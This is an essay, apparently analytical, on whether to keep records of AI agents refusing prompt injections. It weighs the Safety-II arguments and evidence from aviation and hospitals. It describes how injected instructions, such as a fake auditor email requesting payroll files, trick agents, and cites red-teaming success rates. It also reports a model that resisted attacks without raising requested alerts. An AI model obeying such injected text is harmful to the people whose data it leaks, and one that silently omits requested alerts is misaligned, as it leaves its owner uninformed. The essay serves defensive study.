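# Learning from AI agents' successful defenses as well as their failures

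## What a successful defense is and why it usually leaves no record

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as email, files or a web browser. Agents read messages and documents from strangers, some of whom try to manipulate them. When a manipulation works and does damage, someone may write it up for a public database, but usually nobody keeps a record of an agent correctly refusing.

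The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, offers a working one: a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. A chatbot mostly answers the person typing, and a human has to act on a bad answer before much happens, whereas an agent sends the email or deletes the file itself. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, says that a chatbot typically gets a task it can finish in an exchange or two, while an agent gets a goal and has to work out the steps. An account of what an agent did has to cover a whole sequence of reasoning, tool use and reads from memory, while one question and one answer may be enough for a chatbot.

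### Why agents confuse instructions with data

Suppose an agent's owner, the person it works for, asks it to summarize the morning's email. The software around the model combines the developer's standing rules, the owner's request and the emails, in that order, into one text. The model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts one token after another until it has produced an answer or a command to a tool. Nothing in that procedure guarantees that the model will treat the owner's request as an instruction and the emails only as material to summarize.

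*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older software problem that programmers learned to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the database engine never treats what a visitor typed as a command. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because they don't separate data from instructions internally and only predict the next token. The post calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that an outsider can talk into using its privileges.

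Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that label its source, and they train models to give little authority to anything that arrives through a tool, such as a web page or an email. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these tags to identify where text came from. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect which source the model assigned to each piece of text. When they put text written in the style of the model's own reasoning inside user tags, the classifiers still identified it as the model's reasoning with an average probability of 85%, the same as under the correct tags, so the style outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, attacks worked 2% of the time where the measured confusion about sources was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

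*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem, and adds "if attainable". Owners also may not want complete separation. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. An agent that ignored every such statement would be useless for handling refunds. It should act on the claim if it is true, but it can't determine that from the email alone.

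### The vocabulary of attack and defense

Manipulation is any attempt to use deception, pressure or planted instructions to make an agent act against its owner's interests or its own rules. For example, a message might claim to come from the owner's boss and demand a password within five minutes. Prompt injection is manipulation through instructions hidden in material the agent reads, as when a job applicant puts invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing emails.

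Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. For example, a company's engineers might send its agent emails designed to trick it before any customer gets to use it. The attack success rate is the share of attempted manipulations that work, so if 6 of the engineers' 200 emails succeed, the rate is 3%. An incident database collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI systems. A typical entry might describe how someone manipulated a support chatbot into giving them control of a customer's account.

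In a successful defense, an agent faces a real or staged manipulation attempt and does not do what the manipulator wants. Words like "refuse" describe what the agent outputs and does, and are not claims about whether it has an inner life.

### One email, three endings

In an invented case, a bookkeeper at a firm of eighty people has an agent that works through her inbox. One Monday she asks it to deal with anything routine in the morning's mail. One message is from someone posing as the firm's outside auditors. The sender thanks her for Thursday's call, asks for last quarter's payroll files, gives an address to forward them to, and mentions lower down that her email assistant is already authorized to send them.

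Real attacks look much like this. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside security researchers reported in 2025. The email opens with pleasantries about restructuring materials, lists plausible tasks, and says the assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve and process employee profiles. In testing, the attack worked half the time.

In the first ending, the agent complies, and a stranger now has eighty people's salaries and bank details. There is a fair chance somebody eventually notices. The firm may have to tell its staff, a journalist may pick the story up, and an incident database can then open a record, because there is a specific event with an identifiable harm. But the record will be thin. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that existing databases depend on public reports and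 voluntary submissions, which leave out the agent's logs. It discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a crafted email extract confidential data. EchoLeak has an official vulnerability number and public advisories, but an outsider still cannot work out from them why the agent followed the email's instructions.

In the second ending, the agent reads the email and does not send the files. Its summary may or may not mention the attempt to the bookkeeper. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave two models about 4,300 injections that people had written for a public challenge, with instructions to summarize the emails and raise an alert about suspicious content. Neither model ever sent the email the attacker wanted. Llama-3.3-70B flagged 89.8% of the injections, while a Llama model with extra training to resist prompt injection flagged 54.6%. The second model therefore raised no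 alert about nearly half of the attacks it resisted, even though its instructions explicitly asked for alerts.

The software has probably logged the exchange, but logs expire. According to Ezell and colleagues, as of August 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies, and some approved customers had agreements under which it stored nothing by default. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for the logs it requires, though Pustozerova and colleagues note that it prescribes no specific fields for tool calls. Even while a log exists, it is a poor record if nobody has a reason to open it, and unless the agent raised an alert, nothing in the log marks the Monday email as an attack.

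Even if the bookkeeper noticed and submitted the case to the AI Incident Database, its editors would probably turn it away. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines near harm as a chain of events that could readily have produced harm had an external factor not prevented it, and specifies that this factor should not simply be "a built-in safeguard functioning as designed". A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. A refusal that developers trained into a model closely resembles the robot's shutdown. The payroll email could have qualified if the agent had attached the files and the bookkeeper had pressed cancel just in time, but it fails to qualify because the agent needed no help. The rule is sensible for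 a database of harms. The guide also warns against treating every blocked probe as near harm, and a busy inbox could generate many of them.

Other definitions are broader. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a category of "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses, events that could have resulted in harm but did not, as incidents, and adds that no consensus definition had emerged as of July 2025. The refused payroll email could arguably fit under either. But somebody would still have to report it, and there is little reason to. The AI Act's reporting duty covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, so a refusal does not trigger it. OpenAI's bug bounty rewards researchers who find new vulnerabilities. Developers do see many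 refusals themselves. OpenAI states that most of the attacks it knows of, in which someone tries to get ChatGPT to pass secrets to a third party, fail because the agent refuses, but it does not give a count.

In the third ending, the agent never reads the email, either because a spam filter catches it or because the agent stops after fifty messages and this was the fifty-first. The payroll files don't leak, so a count of leaked files would be the same as when the agent refused. The spam filter may have logged the message, but the agent's log has no entry for it because the agent never read it. Counting this as a successful defense would credit the agent with a result that came from the filter or from luck.

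### What refusals might add

Of the three endings, only compliance has much chance of leaving a lasting public record. If refusals were recorded too, would they teach anything that the failures do not, and could the record mislead the people who rely on it?

Supporters of studying refusals expect to learn from comparing them with failures. If an agent sent files in response to one email but refused a nearly identical one, the difference between the emails is a clue to what the agent was reacting to, which failures alone cannot provide. Recording refusals would also help to count the total attempts, which are needed to calculate a failure rate. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 records of publicly disclosed agent events in *The Agent Incident Registry* and caution that nobody can estimate a failure rate from them without that total. Failed attacks may also give early warning. David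 C advises organizations to watch for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the success rates of prompt injection were declining over time, so refusals may make up a growing share of the cases available to study. Much of the general case for studying successes comes from Safety-II, a school of safety science that studies how everyday work goes right.

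A record of successful defenses can make an agent look more robust than it is. A refusal shows that one attack failed on one occasion, and the attack may have been a bad one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant that gave in to fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks. When they used an automated red-teaming loop to target how the assistant read the context (who was asking, and on what authority), 96.7% of attacks succeeded. Someone who had seen only the first result would have badly overestimated the assistant's robustness. Ye and colleagues give a reason to doubt single cases as well. An agent may refuse because it recognizes the email as outside material, which should carry over to new attacks, or because the request resembles an attack from its training, which may not carry over, and it can be impossible to tell which from the output. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues also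 observe in *Agents of Chaos* that a single counterexample demonstrates a vulnerability, while robustness takes extensive evidence. Even a perfect record against payroll fraud could come from an agent that refuses everyone, including real auditors who need the files.

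## Whether to record successes: the Safety-II argument and its critics

Safety scientists have argued for more than a decade over how much anyone can learn from things going well. Erik Hollnagel named the two positions Safety-I, which defines safety as few things going wrong, and Safety-II, which defines it as many things going right. Supporters of Safety-II study everyday success to find out how it happens.

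### The argument for studying what goes right

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) made the Safety-II case to hospitals in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*. They saw very little improvement in the fifteen years since an American report, *To Err Is Human*, had drawn wide attention to medical harm, and they thought hospitals were studying too narrow a set of events.

If an activity fails once in 10,000 times, nearly all the attention goes to that one failure rather than the 9,999 successes. Regulators require a report on it, investigators look for its cause, and a database stores the result. Hospitals fail much more often than this. Hollnagel and colleagues put the failure rate at a few percent of hospitalized patients, or as much as 10%, depending on the method of counting. They also point out that if safety means the absence of accidents, a perfectly safe hospital has nothing to measure,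 and its managers can't show that the money they spent on safety did anything.

The imbalance alone doesn't prove that the 9,999 successes deserve study. If a lamp fails because the bulb burnt out, an electrician learns nothing from examining the evenings when it worked. The case for studying successes therefore depends heavily on the next claim Hollnagel and colleagues make, that success and failure arise in the same way. In Safety-I as they describe it, a system works while every part functions and everyone follows the plan, and an accident means that some part broke. Investigators find the part and fix it. Hollnagel and colleagues accept this reasoning for machines but reject it for hospitals. Doctors and nurses constantly adjust their work to make up for missing time, supplies or information. Usually the adjustments work. Occasionally several of them combine badly and a patient is harmed,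 although nobody did anything they hadn't done many times before. The conditions behind the bad combination may be gone before anyone investigates. Hollnagel and colleagues give a nurse's headache and a quarrel between two departments as examples. An investigator who knows only about the accident may look for a broken part when there wasn't one.

Hollnagel and colleagues call work as planned "work-as-imagined" and work as it actually happens "work-as-done". A clinical guideline on headache or asthma can run to fifty pages or more, and an emergency doctor who read all of it for each such patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Some public health systems technically have over 2,000 policies in force. Staff cope by deciding which parts matter that day, so a manager who knows the hospital only through its policies doesn't know how it runs. Hollnagel and colleagues tell safety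 managers to leave their desks and watch how staff work.

They also advise choosing events to study by frequency rather than severity. They see no reason to think that people learn the most from the worst accidents, and they argue that small, frequent events are easier to understand and change, and may together do more damage than a rare disaster.

The white paper presents Safety-II as a complement to Safety-I, not a reason to abolish accident investigation. It says that familiar methods can deal with most adverse events and that readers should stay alert to the possibility of failure. Hollnagel's books are less consistent on this point. In a 2018 book he wrote that efforts to ensure things go well should replace efforts to prevent them from going wrong. In a 2014 book he wrote that Safety-II reduces the need for large databases of accidents and incidents, because one general description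 of daily work and its normal variation can take the place of hundreds of thousands of cases.

That last point is a problem for anyone who cites Safety-II in support of a database of refusals. Hollnagel's advice to the bookkeeper with the payroll email would be to find out which emailed requests her agent ordinarily acts on, which it passes to her, and what it does when a message is ambiguous. A database of a thousand separate refusals is closer to the incident databases he wanted to shrink.

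Safety-II grew out of resilience engineering, a field that took shape in the 2000s and studies how complex systems cope with surprise. One of the field's founding books was published in 2006 by Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson, who later became Safety-II's harshest critic.

### Leveson's objections

Leveson is an aerospace engineer at MIT who has worked in safety for forty years and helped write the reports on the Columbia shuttle and Deepwater Horizon accidents. She considers Safety-I a straw man that makes Safety-II look new. In *Safety III* (2020), she says she doesn't recognize Safety-I as a description of anything engineers do. Engineers do most of their safety work before an accident. They list the losses that must not occur, identify the system states that could lead to them (called hazards), and design the hazards out where they can. Her later paper for health care, *Safety-III*,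 makes the same point about hospitals, which sterilize instruments without waiting for an infection.

She is persuasive on this, but a field can practice prevention and still neglect its successes. Her objection to the phrase "goes right" is stronger. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while poisoning the river, and hospital patients can enjoy their meals whether or not their care is safe. An organization can therefore increase the number of things that go right without preventing any injuries. And if "goes right" only means that no accident happened, then Hollnagel's statement that it is more important for things to go right than for things not to go wrong is incoherent, because both phrases mean avoiding accidents.

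Leveson also distinguishes reliability from safety. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert. Many modern accidents involve no broken part. When an Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw, its software stopped the crew from using reverse thrust because its conditions for detecting a landing had not been met. Engineers had added that block to prevent crews from using reverse thrust in the air, which is dangerous. The block worked as designed, and the aircraft ran into a mound at the end of the runway.

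Leveson disputes the claim that success and failure arise in the same way, using the example of a driver. A driver who brakes in time avoids the car ahead, and one who doesn't brake hits it. She can't see what the two cases have in common, and she adds that investigators already know why brakes normally stop cars.

A case from Leveson's own later paper fits Hollnagel's claim rather well, though. A nurse did not give a patient a required medication before surgery, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and leaving it out had never mattered, but this was a new kind of operation that required it. Nobody had told the nurse, the usual conversation between doctor and nurse didn't cover it, and the electronic record didn't show whose job it was. The case fits because the same omission had been harmless many times before it caused harm. Leveson takes a different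 lesson from it and would redesign the handover, the record and the assignment of duties. An observer who had watched the nurse's earlier successes might well have concluded that leaving out the medication was safe.

Leveson's most serious worry about learning from success is that it makes people overconfident. She tells a story about her husband, who always fills the car's tank before he comes home, so she stops checking the fuel gauge. One day he doesn't fill it and she is stranded. Similarly, operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. Leveson even says that most major accidents come from the overconfidence that follows success. That is a sweeping claim, but the mechanism is plausible.

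She also rejects the advice to prefer frequent events. That advice relies on an idea from the 1930s that minor and serious workplace accidents occur in a fixed ratio. She argues that in complex systems the two often have different causes, so someone could study every minor incident and learn nothing about what will cause a serious accident.

Yet Leveson strongly defends recording events in which nobody got hurt. Since 1976, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System has taken voluntary reports of hazards and incidents from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Analysts have used these reports to issue warnings and get cockpits redesigned. She objects to treating uneventful operation as evidence of safety. A refused payroll email is more like a pilot's report of a confusing instrument than an uneventful flight, because a hazard appeared and someone can describe it. Leveson accepts that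 people can learn from success, but she ranks it well below learning from failures or from carefully designed experiments.

Her alternative, Safety-III, is a new label for an approach that aerospace and defense engineers have used since the 1950s, with her own extensions. It treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard, and it looks for controls across the whole system, including managers, procedures and regulators. At the bookkeeper's firm, the loss is that a stranger obtains eighty people's bank details. The hazard is an agent that can open the payroll files and send them outside the firm because an email asked it to. A Safety-III engineer would remove the agent's access to those files or require the bookkeeper to approve every outgoing attachment. Either control would work even if the agent was fooled by the email.

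### Cooper's objections, and some attempts at peace

Leveson argues mainly from engineering practice. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, finds no evidence that Safety-II makes anyone safer. He groups Safety-II with two related movements as the "New View" and calls their main tenets untested propositions. He cites a 2018 review of 472 publications on resilience engineering that reported no demonstrated effect on safety performance. A 2017 review of 46 works on safety management found no quantitative studies of whether the approach works.

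Cooper's other main criticism is that the movement has no methods of its own for making work safer. He makes an exception for the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, Hollnagel's technique for mapping the functions in a job and how their variations might combine, but regards it as only a tool for analysis. When companies adopt the New View, he says, they hold briefings before a job, stop work to check for risks and audit compliance, all of which they could have done under the old view. He also points to the Australian construction industry, which has used "positive performance indicators" since 1994. These measure what a company does to manage safety, and researchers have rarely found reliable links between them and safety outcomes.

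Some of Cooper's evidence is weak. He compares deep-sea fishing boats, whose captains decide alone whether to keep fishing in bad conditions, with boats under formal safety rules, which had half the rate of fatal incidents. He presents this as the clearest view yet of the two philosophies in action, but leaving that decision to the captain is hardly an application of Hollnagel's ideas. Cooper also favors a rival approach, behavior-based safety, which he calls one of the most successful in the history of the field. His point about missing evidence still holds, at least for the literature up to 2020.

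Others have tried to keep parts of both sides' arguments. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, responds to a paper by Russell Mannion and Jeffrey Braithwaite (a co-author of the white paper) that presented Safety-II as a new paradigm for patient safety. Lawton argues that the original philosophy of Safety-I already considered whole systems, and that it should not be dismissed because some hospitals practiced it badly. Mannion and Braithwaite (2019) replied to the commentaries on their paper in *Where is Patient Safety Research and Practice Heading?* Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, observes that the literature on all three approaches contains little about risk, and argues that risk analysis methods would help people decide which approach suits which system.

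In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) come close to agreeing with both Hollnagel and Cooper. They say that safety science is stagnating because it makes little empirical progress, which extends Cooper's complaint to the whole field. They also want researchers to mainly study work rather than accidents, and to describe it before prescribing changes. In the summary of the version of his paper printed in 2022, however, Cooper calls the two philosophies "diametrically opposed" and difficult to reconcile.

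The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hollnagel and colleagues argue convincingly that people who read only accident reports will misunderstand how the work gets done, and Leveson makes a convincing case that a good outcome doesn't show the work was safe. Someone can accept both claims, but then has to treat a record of successes as a description of how a system behaves, not as a safety score.

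### Which premises hold for AI agents

Hollnagel and colleagues wrote about doctors and nurses, and they accept that technological components either function or fail. If an AI agent is a component in that sense, most of Safety-II doesn't apply to it. But a language model differs from an infusion pump because nobody specified in advance what it should do with a particular payroll email, and it may respond differently if it receives the same email twice.

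There is also fairly direct evidence that an agent's refusals and failures come from the same process. The link that Ye and colleagues found between confusion about sources and successful attacks looks gradual, with no clean division between a working state and a broken one. The travel refund email also supports this, since a false claim of approval exploits the same ability that lets an agent handle honest requests. So the claim that success and failure arise in the same way holds up for agents, with better data than the white paper offers for hospitals.

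The gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done also exists for AI agents. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a specially trained Llama model. Its developers might have imagined an assistant that resists attacks and warns its owner, but it often resisted attacks without giving any warning. The model had no failures in that test, so a collection of failures would have contained nothing about it. The researchers found the missing alerts only because they examined its successes. This is probably the best single argument for keeping records of refusals, and it holds even if the refusals don't prove the agent safe.

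Logs also make an agent's work easier to observe than a nurse's. A researcher can read each message and tool call in order, and can often rerun the case with one detail changed. Leveson asks how anyone can know that a success would not have become an accident under slightly different circumstances. Hospitals usually have no way to find out, but engineers can test an agent under those circumstances in a copy of the system that has no real payroll files. A recorded success can then be the starting point for the kind of designed experiment that Leveson trusts more.

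The Safety-II argument is weaker where it credits good outcomes to skilled people who adapt to varied work. David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering, doesn't extend that credit to AI agents. In his slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) repeats the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine can't tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it does the right thing for a situation that doesn't exist. An agent that forwards payroll files to fake auditors fits this description, since sending them would be correct if the auditors were real. Current agents are less literal than any machine Wiener knew, and they do adjust to their tasks, but Woods still holds that AI developers overestimate their systems' competence and underestimate the anomalies and surprises of the real world.

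Woods looks for resilience in people and machines working together. He draws on a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of how automation helped or hindered in eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes hid the misbehavior of other automated systems. Safeguards that missed a problem could delay or mislead the crew's diagnosis, and false alerts could push crews into the wrong action. The crews were central to resolving the problems, often by switching systems on or off. Woods also recommends observing how engineers successfully handle incidents that threaten to take down large online services. This is in the spirit of Safety-II, but the successes he would study are those of teams of people using tools.

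For the payroll email, a record of the agent's output alone would therefore leave out much of what Woods wants to study. The record should also show whether the spam filter flagged the message, whether the bookkeeper saw a warning, and what she did about it. If she approves whatever the agent puts in front of her, the firm depends entirely on the agent, and a list of the agent's refusals would not show that.

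Woods's slides are about disruption and poor coordination. Neither they nor the white paper deals with attackers, and this is the weakest part of the analogy with hospitals. A person attacking an agent can study it and return with an attack it is likely to miss, whereas asthma doesn't adapt to what emergency staff overlook. The 1-in-10,000 illustration assumes that tomorrow's events will resemble yesterday's. That assumption can fail badly, as it did for Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant, which resisted a fixed set of attacks and then collapsed against an adaptive one. Its impressive first score depended on which attacks were used as much as on the assistant.

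Hollnagel and colleagues argue that whatever goes wrong has very likely gone right many times before and will very likely go right many times again. An attacker can make the second prediction false, because an attacker who finds wording that gets an agent to release payroll files has every reason to send it again.

Variation lets hospital staff deal with cases that the rules didn't foresee, and the white paper says that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". But variation in an agent's behavior also helps attackers, because they can keep trying. If an agent refuses the request in a certain email nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends it ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Constraints can be justified even when they sometimes do harm. Pilots lock the cockpit door to keep attackers out, but in the Germanwings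 crash the copilot used the lock to keep the captain out and then flew into a mountain. Leveson still considers the lock justified, because people trying to force their way in are a much more likely danger. A rule that the agent may never send payroll files outside the firm without the bookkeeper's approval protects against attackers in a similar way, though it will sometimes delay a real auditor.

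AI agents that run on the same model raise a problem that doesn't arise with the human workers Safety-II was designed around. Two nurses differ in training, experience and mood, so a trick that fools one may not fool the other. Thousands of firms may run agents on the same model. Their instructions and permissions will differ, but a wording that fools the agent at one firm has a fair chance of working at many others, so many agents can fail at once. Woods describes something similar in online infrastructure, where the Amazon Web Services outage of October 20, 2025 cut off critical services for many seemingly unrelated organizations. A shared model also makes it easier to spread what is learned from a success. Nobody outside the ward may hear about a nurse's clever catch, but a developer who learns something from one refusal can retrain the model and improve all of the copies.

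The advice to study frequent events needs the most revision. The attacks that an agent refuses most often are likely to be crude ones sent in bulk, and may have little in common with a careful attack on one firm's payroll. Leveson's objection that small events and disasters have different causes therefore applies fairly strongly here. Several failed attempts from the same source are an exception. David C's advice to watch for failed tool calls assumes that attackers refine their methods, in which case a failed attempt today may be an early version of an attack that succeeds next week. How often an attack occurs matters less than whether it is new or whether someone seems to be improving it.

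The problem Leveson illustrates with a fuel gauge is probably more dangerous with agents than with cars. An owner who has seen six months of correct refusals may stop reading the alerts and then give the agent access to the payroll system. Woods warns that the consequences of misbehavior grow as people delegate more authority to more capable machines. A record of successes could encourage that delegation, especially if a vendor presents the record as a percentage.

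Studying refusals also takes time that could go to other safety work. Cooper mentions a Dutch registry for Parkinson's disease that its operators abandoned because the administrative burden was too high and the reporting too poor to be useful. Software can log an agent's refusals with almost no effort, but somebody has to read them. A firm with only a few hours a month for this should first review any case in which the agent complied and remove permissions the agent doesn't need. After that, the refusals most worth reading are those that closely resemble a case in which the agent complied and those that the agent didn't report to anyone.

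## What happened when other fields studied their successes

Cooper, using evidence up to 2020, complained that nobody had shown that Safety-II makes work safer. By then, people in several fields had been recording successes for years, often without calling it Safety-II, and hospitals have run more studies since. Some of these efforts seem to have helped, but few of the studies had a comparison group, and many measured something other than safety.

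### Watching ordinary flights

In a Line Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA, a trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat during a scheduled flight. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the University of Texas and Delta Air Lines began developing the method in 1994. The observer writes down threats, such as a thunderstorm or a loading error by ground staff, along with the crew's own mistakes and how the crew handled both. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), who helped create the audits, held that crews meet threats and make errors every day, and that what matters is how they manage them. The Flight Safety Foundation lists ten operating characteristics of the method, including voluntary participation and a promise not to punish anyone.

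*Drawing the Line* (Darby, 2012) describes two such audits at IranAir. In the first, in 2009, crews faced at least one threat on 73% of flights and made at least one error on 94%, with as many as 20 errors on a single flight. The airline then changed some operating procedures, its policies on approaches and cockpit distractions, and its training courses. The second audit showed improvement in every subcategory of error.

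The result is encouraging, but the study design was weak. The audits counted errors rather than accidents. Observers watched 132 flights in the first audit and 126 in the second, according to a table from the Flight Safety Foundation, and some aircraft types contributed only ten flights to each. IranAir had no comparison airline, so something else may have reduced the errors. Crews may also have had a better idea the second time of what observers would record.

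IranAir learned mainly from mistakes on successful flights, and much less from what its crews did well. The LOSA manual from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes the audits as a programme for managing human error. Accident reports couldn't have supplied this list of mistakes, though, because it came from ordinary flights. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian similarly found their email assistant's missing alerts by looking for faults in cases that had ended well.

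### Counting what pilots prevent

In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), NASA researchers Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues point out that LOSA has codes for threats and errors but none for good recoveries, which observers describe only in free text. They compare the gap to a story about Allied aircraft in World War II. The military planned to add armor where returning planes had the most bullet holes, until Abraham Wald argued for armoring the places without holes, because planes hit there hadn't come back. Aviation lacks data on successes rather than failures, but drawing conclusions from only one of the two is the same mistake.

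Flight crews deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of flights, usually without trouble. Human error plays a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents, which some people cite as a reason to automate more of the pilot's job. Immanuel Barshi of NASA compares these two figures in a thought experiment. Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of being in a fatal accident on a passenger jet flight at 2 in 10 million. At those rates, crews would handle about two million malfunctions and have about two fatal accidents in ten million flights.

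The contrast doesn't show that pilots prevented two million accidents. Many of the malfunctions may have been minor, and nobody knows how many would have ended badly with a worse crew or no crew. A firm would similarly overstate its agent's success if it counted every crude scam the agent ignored as a prevented loss.

The NASA study was mostly a trial of methods. The researchers interviewed 21 airline pilots about unexpected events, questioned air traffic controllers, and searched flight recorder data for the same kinds of behavior. One flight's data showed that the crew reset the speed early and so avoided flying too fast at 1,000 feet. The recorder showed what the crew did but not why, and a log of an agent's tool calls has the same weakness. The interviews supplied reasons but couldn't show how often such things happen.

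More data doesn't necessarily fix this. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4% fully followed the published descent path. The crews may have had good reasons to deviate, such as avoiding storms, but flight tracks alone don't show whether they did.

Pilots and controllers also told the researchers that so few people report successes because they regard adapting to everyday problems as part of the job. The editors of the AI Incident Database apply similar logic when they reject cases in which a safeguard worked as designed. Holbrook and colleagues also warn about judging actions by their results. Abandoning a takeoff is sometimes safer than continuing and sometimes more dangerous, so pilots would learn the wrong lesson from a database that listed all abandoned takeoffs as good behavior.

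The researchers did not test whether any airline became safer by collecting this kind of data, and such a test would be slow. Fatal accidents are so rare that the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to show up in the statistics. Engineers can more easily test whether a change to an agent helped, because they can send the agent thousands of staged attacks.

### Praising good work in hospitals

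Hospitals have produced most of the recent evidence. In a program called Learning from Excellence, which began in Birmingham, England, in 2014, staff fill in a short form when a colleague does something well. The colleague receives the report, and a small team interviews some of the people involved to find out how the success happened and how to make it more common.

Some of the best results come from PRAISe, a project on sepsis and antibiotics at Birmingham Children's Hospital. *Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Jones, Isaac and colleagues, 2019) describes the project's attempt to cut antimicrobial use in the 31-bed intensive care unit by at least 5%. For six months in 2017, the project team sent positive reports to staff who wrote a model prescription or gave a new antibiotic promptly. It produced 554 reports and followed up 76 with short interviews. Antimicrobial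 use fell 6.5%, from 2.15 doses per bed-day in the same months of 2016 to 2.01. The share of prescriptions that met the project's gold standard rose from 46% to 73%, and the rate of infections caught in care did not change significantly.

The project had no control group, and hospitals in England were already under orders to cut their use of these drugs every year, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Staff also began to review patients' antibiotics more often, although the team hadn't targeted that habit. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have behaved differently because they knew someone was measuring them. One contrast suggests that the feedback itself helped. Prescribing improved among about 30 prescribers who got frequent reports, but staff noted the time at which they decided to treat an infection, a rarer task spread over about 300 people, only 47% of the time.

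PRAISe mixed praise with analysis, and the praise may have caused most of the effect. If so, the result is little evidence about whether a database of refusals would help. A doctor who gets a friendly report may prescribe more carefully the next day, but a report about an agent doesn't change its behavior until somebody retrains it or alters its instructions. The interviews are a closer parallel to such a database, since the team used them to find further improvements, but the study can't separate their effect from that of the praise.

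*Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) reviews tools of this kind in health care, based on a search of literature up to February 2023. The search returned 5,298 records, which yielded 22 articles describing 16 tools. Five of the articles contained no data. Most of the others assessed whether a tool gave insight into daily work or made staff feel better, and few measured patient outcomes. At a French children's hospital, for example, all respondents agreed that excellence reports had helped communication between professions, but none of the changes measured there was statistically significant.

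Besides PRAISe, the review's other striking clinical result came from a British acute medical unit. Staff there chose a "save of the month", worked out why things had gone well, and tried to make those conditions more common. Cardiac arrests fell by more than half, though the exact size of the fall is unclear because the review gives the earlier rate per 100 and the later one per 1,000, which is probably a misprint. The review rates both studies as high quality, but its checklist judges each study by the standards for its type of design, so a study can rate highly without a control group, as PRAISe did.

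*No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture* (Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues, August 2026) was less encouraging. This controlled study compared a Norwegian recovery unit that adopted the program in November 2022 with an intensive care unit in the same hospital that didn't. The two units gave 649 responses to the hospital's annual staff survey, over two rounds before the program began and two after. Relative to the comparison unit, the recovery unit's scores rose slightly for work engagement, teamwork and working conditions, and fell slightly for safety climate, which includes whether staff feel safe speaking up. None of these differences was statistically significant.

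The program may still be useful. The units differed in how sick their patients were and how much training their nurses had, and the recovery unit scored higher from the beginning. According to the study's model, about 90% of that unit's answers on safety climate were already positive, which left little room to improve. The results are also very uncertain. For teamwork, they are consistent with anything from a slight decline to a doubling of the odds of a positive answer. Nobody measured harm to patients.

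Nurses in the same unit had sounded much more positive in interviews. They said the reports made them happier and more confident, but they worried that colleagues who never received one would feel jealous or left out. Partly because of this worry, the unit stopped reading success stories aloud before every shift. The Norwegian researchers note a similar gap in an earlier review of such programs, where 12 of 14 qualitative outcomes were positive but only 7 of 40 quantitative outcomes improved significantly. A company's account of how much it has learned from its agent's refusals deserves similar caution, since it may also be more positive than the measured results.

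The questions on the form matter too. *Implementing Learning from Excellence in a postanaesthesia care unit* (2025), the interview study, reports that the unit at first asked only who had done something excellent and what it was, because praise seemed a good enough goal. After a few weeks, it added questions about what others could learn and how to make the success more common. A log that records only that an agent refused an email is like the first version of the form, because it leaves out what others could learn from the refusal.

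### What happens to the entries

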